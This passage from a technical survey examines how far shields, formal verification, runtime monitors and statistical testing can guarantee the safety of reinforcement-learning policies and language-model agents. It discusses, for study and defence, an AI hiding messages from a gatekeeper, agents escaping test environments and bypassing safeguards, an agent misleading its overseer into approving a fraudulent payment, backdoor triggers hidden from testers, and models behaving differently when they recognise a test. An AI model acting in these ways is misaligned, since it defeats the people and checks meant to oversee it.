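where T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and x equals 1 in unsafe states. There is no longer a minimum over actions, as there was in the earlier calculation for the drone, because the policy π has fixed the action.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this by calling the neural network while it builds the chain. In a later *COOL-MC* paper, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands, and its states record the day of the week, pending orders and the age of the stock. The calculation gave a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps. This figure has no sampling error, unlike an estimate from test runs, but its accuracy depends on the model of demand.

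Gross also tried to explain the policy and found that it relied mainly on the age of the stock. The explanation may help a blood bank manager decide whether to trust the system, but the 2.9% doesn't depend on it. The calculation needs only the policy's action in each state, so black-box access is enough for a policy that always takes the same action given the same observation.

Checking a single policy can also use fewer computing resources than analysing all of them. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) points out that the chain contains only the states the policy can reach, so it may fit in memory when the full model does not. But the result covers only that policy, so engineers have to repeat the calculation if they retrain the network. The calculation also measures the risk without reducing it.

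The agent can also supply the missing information by declaring in advance how it will divide its risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget q. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, must not exceed q, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk. At the hill, the drone starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the east and 0 to the west, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. The agent gains nothing by declaring falsely, because if it has assigned 0 to the west, the shield blocks the fatal route there.

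With this extra information, a shield can achieve what Heck and colleagues proved impossible without it. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, described earlier, use such budgets. Under mild assumptions, every policy they allow is safe and, if the lowest achievable risks are calculated exactly, they rule out no safe policy. *ProSh* (2025) uses estimated costs to adapt the idea to agents that learn without an environment model, and proves a bound on expected cost. The agent's network can remain unreadable, but the agent must be built to state budgets, so engineers can't simply add this kind of shield to an existing policy.

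### Checking first, shielding where the check fails

Knowing the policy can also reduce the computation an absolute shield needs. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. The five best agents in the simpler task, Particle World, had no collisions in 100 random trials. But a verification program, which searches a whole range of inputs for violations, found situations in which each of the five would behave unsafely. A conventional shield prevented all collisions by overriding only 5% to 11% of the actions, but because it checked every action, it made an episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute.

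Their method identifies in advance where the policy needs watching. A fast sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't. The verification program then tries to prove that the policy is safe throughout each safe-looking region, and reclassifies the region as unsafe if the proof fails. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 unsafe regions, too many to search quickly at every step, so a clustering program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The shield runs only when the agent's input falls in one of these merged regions. They may include some safe inputs, which wastes a little time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

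In Particle World, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. Computing time was 41% to 65% lower than with a shield that was always on. The proofs took about two hours per policy. In the second task, where a robot navigates without a map, the savings ranged from 21% to 71%. The researchers skipped the proofs for this task to save time, so its guarantee is only probabilistic.

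This method requires white-box access because the verification program works from the network's weights. The division into regions is valid only for the weights the program checked, so if the agent keeps learning after deployment, engineers have to repeat the proofs after each update or go back to running the shield at every step.

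## Do such guarantees extend to agents that act on computers and in open environments?

Guarantees that do not depend on the agent's internals extend to agents that act on computers if software can detect harmful actions and the agent can act only through that software. They do not extend to harm that depends on what a message means to its readers. Many current agents are language models, trained first to predict text and then, partly by reinforcement learning, to carry out tasks. They run code, send messages and spend money. Suppose one handles a company's accounts, reading files, paying suppliers and writing reports for the finance manager. A rule against paying strangers resembles the drone's rule against hitting buildings. But the drone's shield also relied on a model of the wind, and nobody has a comparable model of how a manager will react to a report.

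### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for open environments. Its framework has three components. A world model, or what we have called an environment model, describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or other checkable evidence, that the system meets the specification according to the model. The drone's shield had small versions of all three: the windy grid, the rule against collisions and the backward calculation.

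The framework requires much more of the model than a shield for a grid does. The model must cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should include too many possible effects rather than too few. It must also cover possibilities that nobody can assign a probability to. The verifier can produce a proof for all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Where neither is available, the framework allows an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows.

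None of this requires anyone to understand the agent. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. The AI can compute in any way, but it must submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard, so the gatekeeper can be a simple program. Ammann adds a defence against an AI that hides messages in its choice of solution. If the AI must also prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only submit that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

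### Modelling the world and defining harm

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars showed that the software would not fail through its own bugs. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so the proof did not address the other 80%.

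The two sides debated this in most detail for machines that synthesise DNA. According to Dickson, proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that the model behind a guarantee must never be wrong but need not be exact. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as a shield blocks moves that might have turned out fine. It would not cover every danger because, as Dickson points out, someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

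Omohundro's version is easier to prove. A biosafety board decides which sequences are harmful and lists the permitted ones, so the proof only has to show that the machine makes nothing outside the list.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. This difficulty remains when the model is learned from data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Safe World Models* that a program searching for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model that is accurate on average may therefore be wrong about the action the agent chooses. Ammann suggests comparing the model's predictions with observations during operation and switching to a cautious backup when they diverge. As with a Simplex monitor, the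 switch has to happen early enough for the backup to prevent harm.

Specifying harm is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general. Ammann answers that engineers can write narrower specifications for each setting, such as which states an electrical grid must avoid, and that people can inspect and dispute a written specification. But she concedes that natural language is too open for this, and does not consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates exclude natural language when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of current AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. For the accounts agent, this objection applies much more to the reports than to the payments.

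### From gatekeepers to verified software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. It started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to build a gatekeeper and to provide quantitative guarantees for AI like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

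ARIA has since narrowed this aim. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The programme had also hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that rapid progress disproved the assumption that companies might not release high-risk AI openly. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in the programme's revised thesis (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

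The programme now mainly aims to have AI agents write software and prove it correct, with a small trusted program checking the proofs. Dickson's objection has less force here, because a program is a system of symbols. As a precedent, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, in an earlier American military research programme. A verified firewall would stop a forbidden connection whether or not anyone understood the agent attempting it, but it would not guarantee anything about an agent that already has permission to act behind the firewall.

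### A proof that allows for any action

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a guarantee for agents that do have permission to act. The proof covers the agent framework, the software that receives a language model's chosen action and carries it out or blocks it. The framework is conventional code, so engineers can verify it even though they can't verify the model. The proof assumes that the model can return any action whose type is on the framework's list, which for the accounts agent would include paying £10 million to a stranger.

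The theorem has two premises. First, every step in an abstract description of the framework obeys the policy, here meaning the rules about permitted effects, for every sequence of actions the model could return. Second, every step in a more detailed description matches an abstract step with the same action, and if the abstract step obeys the rules, so does the detailed one. It follows that every step in the detailed description obeys the rules, whatever the model does. For any detailed run, the proof builds the matching abstract run step by step. Since all abstract runs obey the rules, the detailed run does too.

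This is the same strategy as the proof for shields, which also covered every policy. It needs no model of how the outside world responds, because the rules concern only what the framework does. Moon and Varshney applied it to PocketFlow, a minimal framework, using an interface with four types of action. They proved that an agent can read files only inside its workspace, use only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

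To apply the theorem to the real world, engineers must assume that every external effect of the agent passes through the checked interface. If the accounts agent can open a network connection directly from Python, the guarantee does not cover what it sends. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands also weakens the guarantee, because the framework can ensure that the agent uses only the permitted shell, but the agent can do almost anything through that shell.

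Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable model is no better at defeating the framework through the interface, though it may be better at finding a way around it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which isolates the agent's process from the rest of the computer. Their proof also does not cover timing, hardware faults or several processes running at once.

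A proof can also succeed without protecting anything. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications from a template. In one test, the template had no field for the agent's sensitive effects. When the language model could see the framework's source code, it left the nearest field blank. The safety condition then held only because there was nothing to check, and the specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks.

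### Actions that are harmful only in combination

Coding agents usually need a shell, and whether a shell command is harmful can depend on the commands that came before it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a filter that examines commands one at a time must allow both or block both.

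Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It keeps the results only if they comply with the policy. To connect one command with the next, it keeps a label σ(f) for each file f and a label T for the agent's working memory. Suppose the labels are Public and Sensitive, and let ⊔ mean the stricter of two labels. In simplified form, the rules are:

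- Copying f to g sets σ(g) to σ(f).
- Reading f changes T to T ⊔ σ(f).
- Writing to g changes σ(g) to σ(g) ⊔ T.

The copy makes the report Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. The label would follow the inventory through any number of intermediate files.

Because Tether ignores the agent's internals, its last two rules have to be cautious. Once the agent has read the inventory, Tether labels everything the agent writes as Sensitive, since any of it might contain inventory information. A reliable account of which information the network had used could in principle permit a looser rule. Without one, Tether has to assume the worst, as the pessimistic shield did. This caution also avoids the limit in Schneider's result that a monitor can't enforce rules that compare different runs. Exact secrecy is such a rule. A ban on sending out anything labelled Sensitive is stricter, but a monitor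 can check it within a single run.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on 344 recorded attacks and 1,590 harmless runs from two sets of coding tasks. It stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data or access, and attacks that involve systems Tether can't trace, such as databases, though Tether can block all contact with those systems. The researchers proved general properties of the policy engine, but they tested the component that works out what a command did without proving anything about it.

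### Actions that are harmful only in context

Whether an action is harmful can depend on context. An airline's agent, for example, is allowed to cancel some reservations but not others. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that in common test environments the booking tools accept any correctly formatted request, while the company's policy is in a text document that the model is supposed to follow. If the database records which tickets are refundable, a filter can look this up. If the agent relies on a passenger's unverified claim, the filter can require a document, but it can't determine whether the claim is true.

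A filter can therefore handle combinations and context when the relevant facts are in records that the agent can't falsify. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after checking recorded attacks against rules about sequences of actions. These rules require trustworthy records of where data came from.

Someone must also translate the written policy into precise rules, and a filter will enforce those rules even if the translation is wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies this translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

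The effect of safety filters on agents' usefulness varies between studies. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that agents made at least 33 forbidden tool calls without its filter and none with it. When the filter explained its refusals, task success did not change significantly. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak, so neither result settles how much such filters usually reduce task success.

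### Harm that lies in meaning

Suppose the accounts agent writes a misleading report. It has permission to write the file and send it to the manager, and neither action reveals that the report is misleading. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee because judging them requires interpreting what the model wrote.

Software can check parts of the report. For example, a filter could catch any figure that doesn't match the company's ledger. But the agent could still mislead the manager with correct figures by leaving out an important one. Dickson makes the same point about genuine photographs shown out of context. Researchers also design protocols in which people or trusted models supervise an untrusted model, and these can reduce such risks but not rule them out.

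An agent can also cause harm without violating a guarantee about its actions, by misleading the person who approves them. Suppose the payment rule forbids any transfer to a new supplier without the manager's approval. An agent whose goal is to pay a fraudulent supplier can write a report that persuades the manager to approve the transfer. The framework enforces the rule correctly and every effect passes through the checked interface, but the money still goes to the fraudster. To rule this out, engineers would need to specify what counts as misleading the manager and model how the manager responds to evidence.

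## What can be guaranteed by testing behaviour alone?

Testing can guarantee that an agent rarely fails under the test conditions, as long as people can recognise a failure. The company with the accounts agent has no model of how its manager will react to a report, but it can ask auditors to check a random sample of reports and count the misleading ones.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent fails with probability ε on each trial, and the trials are independent. All n trials pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 1 − ε is never more than exp(−ε), this probability is at most exp(−εn), which falls to η or less once

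n ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

With that many trials, testers have a chance of at least 1 − η of seeing a failure. For ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05, the formula gives 2,996 trials. If auditors check 2,996 reports and find none misleading, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one report in a thousand is misleading. Here, 95% confidence means that an agent that misled once in a thousand reports would pass the test at most 5% of the time. If the auditors find one misleading report, they need about 4,750 reports in total to support the same conclusion.

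Reaching 99% confidence takes only 4,606 trials, but ruling out a failure that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many trials. The trials must also be independent. Successive steps of one drone flight share the same weather and route, so each trial has to be a whole flight. If engineers retrain the network, they have a new policy and must start the count again.

This bound never reaches zero, however long the testing goes on. But if a policy can receive only a small number of observations, and always responds to the same observation with the same action, testers can try every observation. Suppose a drone's policy observes only its cell in a 10 × 10 grid and one of eight wind directions. Testers can then learn its action for every observation with 800 queries, and with an environment model, engineers can work out whether the closed loop is safe. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible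 as observations get richer. Even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

### Road deaths

Some failures have to be so rare that it takes years of testing to show they are rare enough. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

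That calculation assumes perfect performance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, cites another RAND figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement over human drivers. He objects that the underlying formula is inaccurate when there are few crashes, but the required distance is large under any formula. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety from deaths or injuries before the cars went on general sale.

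The largest published record since then comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. They had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Three crashes are too few to determine the rate precisely, but a 95% upper bound is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

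The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached similar conclusions from an earlier part of this record. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. It could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish how far their cars drive.

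Checking these results doesn't require knowing how the cars choose their actions, so nobody has to interpret a network. But the results apply to a particular service, on surface streets in cities with little snow, with remote staff who can advise a car in an unusual situation. The figures also combine many software releases, and a new release could be worse than the average of the old ones. Waymo uses a separate approval process to decide whether each release is ready.

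Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. A specialist in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose a car's death rate is either 0.1 or 10 per 100 million miles. If engineers initially give the dangerous rate a probability of 10%, then 30 million miles without a death reduce it to about 0.6%. If they start at 50%, the same miles reduce it to about 5%, and they need much more driving to become as confident. The specialist acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to establish this way. The initial confidence also has to come from something other than the test drives, which could be a sound explanation of the car's internals or a proof about its braking system.

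### Failures that tests rarely trigger

A car that drives well on dry roads may crash in snow. Snow is then a trigger, an input condition, rare in testing, under which an agent behaves differently. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far testers can misjudge an agent with a trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of inputs in deployment. Let L be the amount by which it raises the agent's average loss, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. The testers draw m random test inputs, see only the outputs, and estimate the average loss in deployment. Whatever method they use, there is an agent for which their expected error is at least

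(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

To see why, we can compare a safe agent with one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. If both receive the same m test inputs, then with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none contains the trigger and the two agents produce the same record. The testers then give the same estimate for both. But the agents' true losses differ by at least δL, so the errors in the two estimates add up to at least δL, and at least one is δL/2 or more. Averaged over the possible test samples, the expected error for one of the agents is at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is twice Srivastava's bound, because his proof goes through hypothesis testing, which loses a factor of two.

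Suppose a car always crashes in snow, and it snows on one test trip in 10,000 but on every trip in the town where a company will use the car. After 1,000 test trips, there is a 90% chance that none had snow, and the expected error is at least 0.23 by Srivastava's bound. After 30,000 trips, that chance falls to 5% and the bound to about 0.01. Under the theorem, as under the basic formula, testing starts to work once the number of trials is well above 1/ε. Testers who detect the trigger still need information about deployment, such as how often it snows in the town, to estimate the risk there.

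The theorem also concerns the worst case. Srivastava constructs agents that defeat the tests but does not show that ordinary training produces them. He assumes that testers draw inputs at random, but real testers can seek out conditions that worry them, for example by going to the mountains to test in snow.

In Srivastava's second theorem, the testers can choose each input after seeing the earlier results. To keep them from finding the trigger, he scatters it across the inputs. A random function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the agent misbehaves when the number is below ε. However the testers choose, each new input has probability ε of hitting the trigger, so m queries find it with probability at most mε. But the trigger also occurs at rate ε on average in deployment, so the lower bound on the error is only (εL/4)(1 − mε). With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and m = 100, the bound is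 about 0.0002. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't make a trigger much more common in deployment than in testing, so it does not produce an agent that seems safe to adaptive testers and then fails most of the time.

Cryptography can hide an agent's trigger for unsafe behaviour from testers. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the agent is a pair of long strings (x, y), and the trigger is present when f(y) = x. Someone with the key can find a matching y for any x, and so can put the trigger in every input during deployment. Testers who guess pairs of 128-bit strings at random find the trigger less than once in 10³⁸ attempts. Even if they choose each query based on the agent's earlier responses, they can't tell this agent from a safe one in any realistic amount of time.

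The result assumes that testers cannot compute the one-way function f, which is unusual because in most uses of such functions anyone can. If testers could compute f, they could pick any y, calculate x = f(y) and trigger the agent. The function therefore has to be hidden inside the network. An evaluator with white-box access who found it there could trigger the failure in the same way, though other constructions hide backdoors even from people who can read the weights.

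The proof also does not account for an easier attack. With the RSA function, a standard trapdoor function, the pair (1, 1) matches for every key, so a tester can try it without computing anything. Using a function whose outputs nobody can predict would prevent this attack. The remaining threat is a deliberate backdoor and an attacker who activates it, which is a different problem from a failure in conditions nobody tested, such as a car driving in snow.

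### Does reading the network remove the barrier?

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a theorem about white-box access. The evaluator now has a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the network's internal activity whether the trigger is present. The probe's quality γ is 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance. To estimate the average loss in deployment to within t, with probability at least 1 − η, the theorem asks for

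m ≥ (18 / γ²t²) · ln(12/η)

samples from deployment, and the same number from testing. The rarity of the trigger does not appear in the formula, and Srivastava concludes that probing bypasses the barrier that black-box testers face.

But the evaluator with the probe also receives samples from deployment and knows how accurate the probe is. The black-box testers had neither advantage. Suppose they receive the same deployment samples and can observe the loss on each one. They can then forget about triggers and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value, guarantees an error of at most t, with probability at least 1 − η, after

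m ≥ ln(2/η) / (2t²)

samples. For t = η = 0.05, that is 738. Srivastava's formula asks for about 39,500 samples of each kind, even with a perfect probe.

This doesn't mean a probe makes the task harder, because both formulas give numbers that are sufficient but may not be minimal, and a better analysis might lower the larger one. An evaluator with white-box access can also ignore the probe and take the average. But the theorem is not evidence that access to internals removes the barrier, since the deployment data remove it without that access.

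The proof of the probe theorem also has errors. It estimates the loss on trigger inputs from the test samples, where triggers are rare, but applies Hoeffding's inequality as if every test sample contributed to that estimate. If the trigger occurs in one test input in a thousand, 39,500 samples contain about 40 triggers, which guarantees the estimate only to within about 0.2. If it occurs in one input in a billion, the samples will almost certainly contain none. The correction for an imperfect probe is also wrong. A probe that raises no false alarms but misses half the triggers would measure the loss on trigger inputs correctly, but the correction would double it.

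A probe could still be valuable when losses are hard to observe, since a misleading report may go unnoticed for months. If engineers knew that an internal signal was on whenever the accounts agent was misleading someone, they could check for it whenever the agent wrote a report, before any damage appeared. They would first need to know how often the probe misses. The direct way to measure this is to test the probe on cases in which the agent is known to be misleading, but engineers have no such cases for an unknown trigger. An explanation of how the network produces the signal might establish the probe's accuracy instead. Srivastava's theorem takes that accuracy as given.

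### Learning from another policy's records

A hospital can't test a new treatment policy on 3,000 patients just to see how often it causes harm. Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under a different policy to estimate how the new one would perform. A best guess is not enough for safety, so the aim, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes it, is a lower bound on the new policy's value that is correct with a confidence chosen in advance.

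The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one. Suppose an old drone policy took a shortcut on 10% of flights and a new one would take it on 80%. Each recorded shortcut flight counts 0.8/0.1 = 8 times, and each flight by the long route counts 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22 times. If 5 of 1,000 recorded flights crashed, all of them on the shortcut, the estimated crash rate for the new policy is 5 × 8/1,000 = 4%.

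When a flight involves several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) and b(a|s) are the probabilities with which the new and old policies choose action a in state s. The probabilities of the wind and other outside events are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the method needs no environment model. It does need the action probabilities, which requires a little more than black-box access but much less than an explanation of the network. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) points out that typical estimators of this kind require the old policy's probabilities to be known, which is often a problem. Its alternative finds a set of value functions consistent with the data at the chosen confidence level and uses the highest and lowest values in the set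 as bounds.

Researchers use inequalities similar to Hoeffding's to turn a weighted average into a guarantee. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) presents a method that uses one that accounts for how much the results vary, and deploys a new policy only when the bounds support it. The paper notes that estimates vary widely when the old policy rarely took the recorded actions. Long episodes make this much worse. If a flight contains ten decisions that each have a ratio of 8, its weight is 8¹⁰, or about a billion, so that one flight can outweigh all the others in the log.

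If the old policy never took an action, the log contains no direct evidence about its consequences. For a simple one-decision problem, *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) proves a lower bound on the error based on the probability that some set of actions never appears in the data. As in the argument about triggers, two environments that differ only in what follows a missing action produce the same log, so no method can tell them apart. An action that the old policy takes with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 1,000 decisions.

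Off-policy evaluation corrects for a change of policy, but the standard correction assumes that the environment stays the same. If the hospital begins to treat older patients, or a new drug changes how they respond, the weights still reflect the old conditions. Wang and Gao (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, make the estimate more robust by calculating the best and worst results over a set of probability distributions. For their guarantee to hold and be useful, the set must be large enough to include the true distribution but small enough to keep the bounds reasonably narrow.

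### Certificates for language models

Testers can issue a statistical certificate that bounds a language model's failure rate over a stated distribution of prompts. They might combine a list of request templates with a list of topics, draw combinations at random and judge each reply. If 3 of 1,000 replies are harmful, the testers can certify with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.8% of replies to prompts drawn this way are harmful.

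The bound depends on how reliably the testers detect harmful replies. If they use a second model to identify them and it misses half, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 1.6%. For an agent that carries out tasks, each trial must also include everything it does with its tools, because an agent that gives a harmless first reply may still take a harmful action later.

A more basic problem is that users don't draw their prompts from the testers' distribution. Someone who finds one prompt that produces a harmful reply can send it a million times. The certificate is still correct for the distribution that was tested, but it doesn't apply to this user. If the model can recognise a test, the change from testing to deployment may itself trigger different behaviour, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

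A certificate can allow for a limited change in conditions. The failure rate can rise by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that testing and deployment give to any event. If that difference is 5 percentage points, a certified rate of 0.1% becomes a guarantee of only 5.1%, because the model might fail on all the additional inputs. If engineers can instead show that no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the rate can rise at most tenfold, to 1%. No such multiple exists for a car tested without snow and deployed in a snowy town, because snow had zero probability in the tests.

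More testing doesn't reveal how much the agent's inputs will change in deployment. To find out, engineers have to compare the inputs from testing with those from deployment, which they can do without examining the network's internals. This works for common differences such as the weather, but a secret phrase that activates a backdoor may be as hard to spot among the inputs as in the agent's behaviour.

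Testers can avoid the problem for a time by sampling from deployment. If they check 2,996 randomly chosen reports that the accounts agent has sent to the manager and find none misleading, the bound of one in a thousand applies directly to current use. But any failures they count have already affected someone, and the bound may no longer hold when the company gives the agent a new task.

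## Can a neural network policy be proved safe without anyone understanding it?

Neural network verification can prove facts about a policy from its weights, so it requires white-box access but not interpretability: nobody has to know how the network reaches its decisions. Researchers now routinely prove facts about single decisions by small networks. Proofs about a whole drive or flight also need a model of the environment, and so far they cover only small systems.

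### Proving a fact about one decision

To state a single-step property, an engineer picks a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and asks whether any input in X produces an output in Y. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot never drives forward into an obstacle straight ahead. Here X contains every sensor reading within some margin of that situation, and Y contains every output that rates *forward* at least as highly as turning left or right.

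Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish falsification, which searches for a faulty input, from verification, which has to cover every input in X. Verification is possible because networks consist of simple operations. Many use only weighted sums and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a drone's policy computes its vertical speed u from a sensor reading x between 0 and 1:

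u = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5)

A negative u means the drone is descending. Its engineers want to prove that it never descends faster than 0.25 metres per second, which means proving that u ≥ −0.25.

One method, constraint solving, searches for an x between 0 and 1 that makes u less than −0.25. Each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Since x is never negative, the first ReLU always outputs x. If the second is off, u = x, which can't be below −0.25. If it is on, u = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is below −0.25 only when x is more than 1.25. Neither case has a solution between 0 and 1, so the property holds. The solver would have returned any solution as a counterexample.

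The other method, bound propagation, pushes a whole range of inputs through the network one operation at a time. Here it fails at first, and the program splits the range and tries again:

| Range of x | relu(x) | 2·relu(x − 0.5) | Bounds on u | u ≥ −0.25 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | no |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | no |
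| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 | yes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.5 | yes |

The first attempt fails because it allows the first term to be 0 while the second is 1, which would require x to be 0 and 1 at once. Smaller ranges allow fewer such impossible combinations. The three ranges on which the check succeeds cover all values of x, so together these checks prove the property.

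Better tools propagate straight-line bounds instead of plain numbers. Between 0 and 1, relu(x − 0.5) is never more than 0.5x, so u is at least x − 2·0.5x = 0. This proves more than the engineers asked for, without any splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the leading verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting and work on many pieces in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). A person could prove the same result in one line by noticing that u is the smaller of x and 1 − x, but the programs can prove it without using that fact.

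### Why the worst cases are hard

Each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 of them give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can skip most of these, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

The drone's function helps show why. One kind of puzzle asks whether some choice of yes or no for a, b, c and so on makes every statement in a list true, where a statement might be "a or b or not c". If yes is 1 and no is 0, the function u can force every input to be one or the other. Between 0 and 1, u is zero only at the two ends, so requiring u(a) + u(b) + u(c) + … = 0 leaves only 0 and 1 as possible inputs. One more ReLU for each statement outputs 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. For the example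 above, it is relu(c − a − b). The sum and all the ReLU outputs can be zero together only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can verify the network can solve the puzzle. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode such puzzles with known answers, to test whether verifiers get them right.

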